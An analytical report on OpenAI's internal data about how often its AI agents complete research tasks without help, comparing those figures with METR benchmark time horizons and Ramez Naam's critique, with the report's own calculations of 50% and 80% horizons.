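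The rates count only tasks that agents completed on their own, which leaves out much useful work. According to Irtafax's *OpenAI заявила, що її AI-агенти вже виконують у 3,1 раза більше роботи*, OpenAI's September report found that over the previous six months, more than half of the successful runs on four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents* reports less precisely that jobs of that length needed a person more than half the time, which could include failed runs. If Irtafax's version is right and both OpenAI reports count success in the same way, agents finished more than twice as many of these tasks with occasional help available as they did alone.

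Success also varied widely by kind of work. The next table combines figures taken directly from OpenAI with others from its report that TechRadar cited in *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* and the Russian technology site iXBT cited in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Some rows are broad categories and others are single tasks, so they may overlap.

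| Kind of work | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code to run finished models | 25% |

How easy a task is to check doesn't explain this order of success rates. Agents have the lowest success rate on code for running a model, even though engineers can test whether it is fast and gives the right output. They do well at writing explanations for colleagues, which have no answer key. Task length may explain part of the difference, since checking on a training run can take a few minutes, while changing the software that runs a model for millions of users may take days. The published breakdown doesn't separate the effect of length from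 that of ease of checking.

OpenAI also asked its researchers where the main ideas behind two recent models came from. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) reports that researchers who worked on pretraining, the first large stage of training, credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released on the day of the report, some pretraining researchers had developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said that Codex had identified key insights, and another said that their idea only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring credited people with all the ideas they named for both models.

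A few employees' recollections of working with models they built are weak evidence of how research at OpenAI is changing. They are consistent with the results of METR's judgment tasks, where models were close to the minimum standard but not yet useful. Researchers told OpenAI that the agents lack "research taste" and that their output needs close checking. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage in ideas for long.

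Researchers use the agents despite their high failure rate. In October, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agent time a day at OpenAI's list prices, up from a little over $600 in mid-August. Agents did the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, 11 times as much as in May. In a small poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. An agent that fails half the time can still be useful if a failed attempt takes little of the user's time or money and is easy to recognise.

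It is too early to tell how this surge has affected the pace of progress. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports that OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, while Epoch AI's public trend has been 14 points a year since late 2024. The difference is small, and OpenAI's figure mostly covers months before its researchers used agents heavily.

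### Sixteen minutes, nine minutes and a working week

The author and investor Ramez Naam has made the strongest case that benchmark charts mislead people about real research. He puts the 80% time horizon at 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. Converting ECI scores into time horizons gives about nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times as long, and about six hours for Google, 41 times as long. Naam also argues that the original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

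Google's figure comes from a chart it published with Gemini 4 Argon, the model it announced in September. The chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show growth. Naam's claim that real-world horizons are growing much more slowly than the forecasts therefore depends on OpenAI's data alone.

Naam accepts that part of the gap comes from METR timing people who are new to a project. He notes that METR expected experts to be up to ten times as fast as its testers, but dividing by ten still leaves gaps of about three and four times. The correction also assumes that OpenAI's estimates describe its own experienced researchers, and it would be much smaller if they describe a newcomer.

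The benchmark side of the comparison is also uncertain. METR's 80% horizons were originally four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which would put Astra's 80% horizon at roughly seven to ten hours and support the figure of nine hours. But the ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 was almost 11, which would put Astra's 80% horizon at under four hours, about 14 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. An expert's greater speed could explain almost all of that gap.

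The commentator Richard Hanania cites Naam's chart against a critic who had inferred very short timelines from METR's chart and the ECI. Naam's chart is fair evidence of how much agents can do today. Whether it also counts against the growth rate depends on how one estimates an 80% horizon from data in which no success rate is above 46%.

### Growth at 50% and at 80%

In the earlier fit of METR's type of curve to OpenAI's two task-length bands, the 50% horizon more than doubled between March and October, while the 80% horizon barely grew. Both horizons are this report's own calculations, and neither OpenAI nor Naam reports them. The steps below show why the two horizons grew so differently. Each band is placed at its geometric midpoint, which is 2.8 hours (170 minutes) for the shorter tasks and 5.7 hours for the longer ones.

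In March, the odds of success were 0.30 on the shorter tasks (170 minutes) and 0.15 on the longer ones, so doubling the length halved the odds. At that rate, a 50% success rate (odds of 1) requires tasks about 3.3 times shorter, or 51 minutes. An 80% success rate (odds of 4) requires tasks another four times shorter, or about 13 minutes.

In October, the odds of success were 0.85 and 0.54. Doubling the task length reduced them by only 37%, so the curve is flatter than before. The 50% horizon is 133 minutes, close to the length of the measured tasks. But because the curve is flat, the length has to fall by a factor of eight, to about 16 minutes, before success rises to 80%.

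| Success rate | March | October | Growth in seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 2.6 times |
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 90% | 5.6 minutes | 4.8 minutes | 0.9 times |

Depending on the success rate chosen, the horizon calculated from the same four numbers can double every five months, grow very little or shrink. This choice may explain much of the dispute over growth between Naam and the forecasters.

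The last row gives us reason to doubt the method, because it implies that October's agents were worse than March's at tasks of about five minutes, which is hard to believe. The 80% horizon is also very sensitive to small errors in the rates for each band. If the October rate for the longer band were 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would be 24 minutes. If it were 37%, the horizon would be under ten minutes. Over the same range, the 50% horizon would only vary between 126 and 139 minutes.

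March's figures are just as sensitive. If we allow an error of two points in the longer band in both months, the 80% horizon could have more than quadrupled or fallen by more than half, while the 50% horizon would have grown by a factor of between 1.9 and 4.0. Estimating the 80% horizon reliably requires success rates for tasks short enough that agents pass about 80% of them.

Naam calculated his own estimate differently, and it matches the 16 minutes above only by coincidence. He used OpenAI's monthly series and raised the result to allow for bad requests and tool errors, while the 16 minutes include no such allowance.

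The odds of success in OpenAI's table can be compared with METR's trend without extrapolation. If the horizon doubles every 3.6 months and β, the steepness of METR's type of curve, is between 0.6 and 1, the odds of success on tasks of a fixed length rise by a factor of 2.2 to 3.9 in seven months. At OpenAI, these odds rose by factors of 2.9 and 3.6. Agents at OpenAI therefore improved on tasks of two to eight hours about as fast as we would expect from METR's chart, though from a much lower level.

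The gap also changes in size at a 50% success rate, where Astra's horizon of roughly 40 hours on METR's suite is 18 times the 133 minutes from OpenAI's records. METR's maintainers were up to 18 times as fast as its contractors, so differences in background knowledge could in principle explain the whole gap. If those differences accounted for a factor of ten, the figure Naam uses, a factor of less than two would remain unexplained.

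### Impossible requests and harder ones

Researchers sometimes make requests that no agent could fulfil, because they are ambiguous, the task is impossible or a tool is broken. Like faulty benchmark tasks, these requests limit how high the success rate can go.

The next table repeats the two-band calculation after removing impossible requests. For example, if 10% of requests are impossible, a success rate of 46% on all requests is 51% on the possible ones.

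| Impossible requests | 80% horizon in March | 80% horizon in October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |
| 10% | 15 minutes | 26 minutes | 1.7 times |
| 20% | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 2.3 times |

Removing the impossible requests raises October's horizon more than March's, just as correcting an answer key helps strong models most. If a fifth of requests were impossible in both months, the 80% horizon doubled about every six months, nearly as fast as the 50% horizon in the unadjusted figures. Nobody outside OpenAI knows the true share. On these two bands, an allowance for impossible requests that has a modest effect on the level of the horizon has a large effect on its growth, although Naam writes that his conclusions change little under different allowances.

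The mix of tasks may also have changed between March and October. According to Help Net Security, researchers have been giving agents longer and more complex work as the models improve. If October's three-hour tasks were harder than March's, the success rates understate how much the agents improved.

OpenAI warns of a bias in the other direction, because part of the increase may come from researchers choosing different tasks to delegate. They may have learned which jobs suit an agent. For example, if half of all requests are for monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are for code to run finished models, where they succeed 25% of the time, the overall success rate is 52%. If monitoring grows to 70% of requests, the overall rate rises to 63%, although the agents are no better at either job.

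A change of this kind may explain one of Naam's more surprising findings. Faisal reports that, by Naam's estimate, the gap between forecasts and real work has roughly tripled since June. A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by a factor of only 2.2 in four months. If Naam measured the gap against a trend with that pace, it could have tripled only if OpenAI's 80% horizon had shrunk by more than a quarter. It is more likely that the tasks changed, or that the estimate is noisy, than that the agents got worse. If Naam instead measured the gap against *AI 2027*, whose curve keeps steepening, it could have tripled even while real horizons grew.

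OpenAI could test whether better results came from better agents or different tasks by having its current agents redo a sample of the work that researchers delegated in March, with the same instructions and files. If they passed many more of those tasks than the March agents did, that would show that the agents had improved. Running the March agents on October's tasks would show whether the tasks had become harder.
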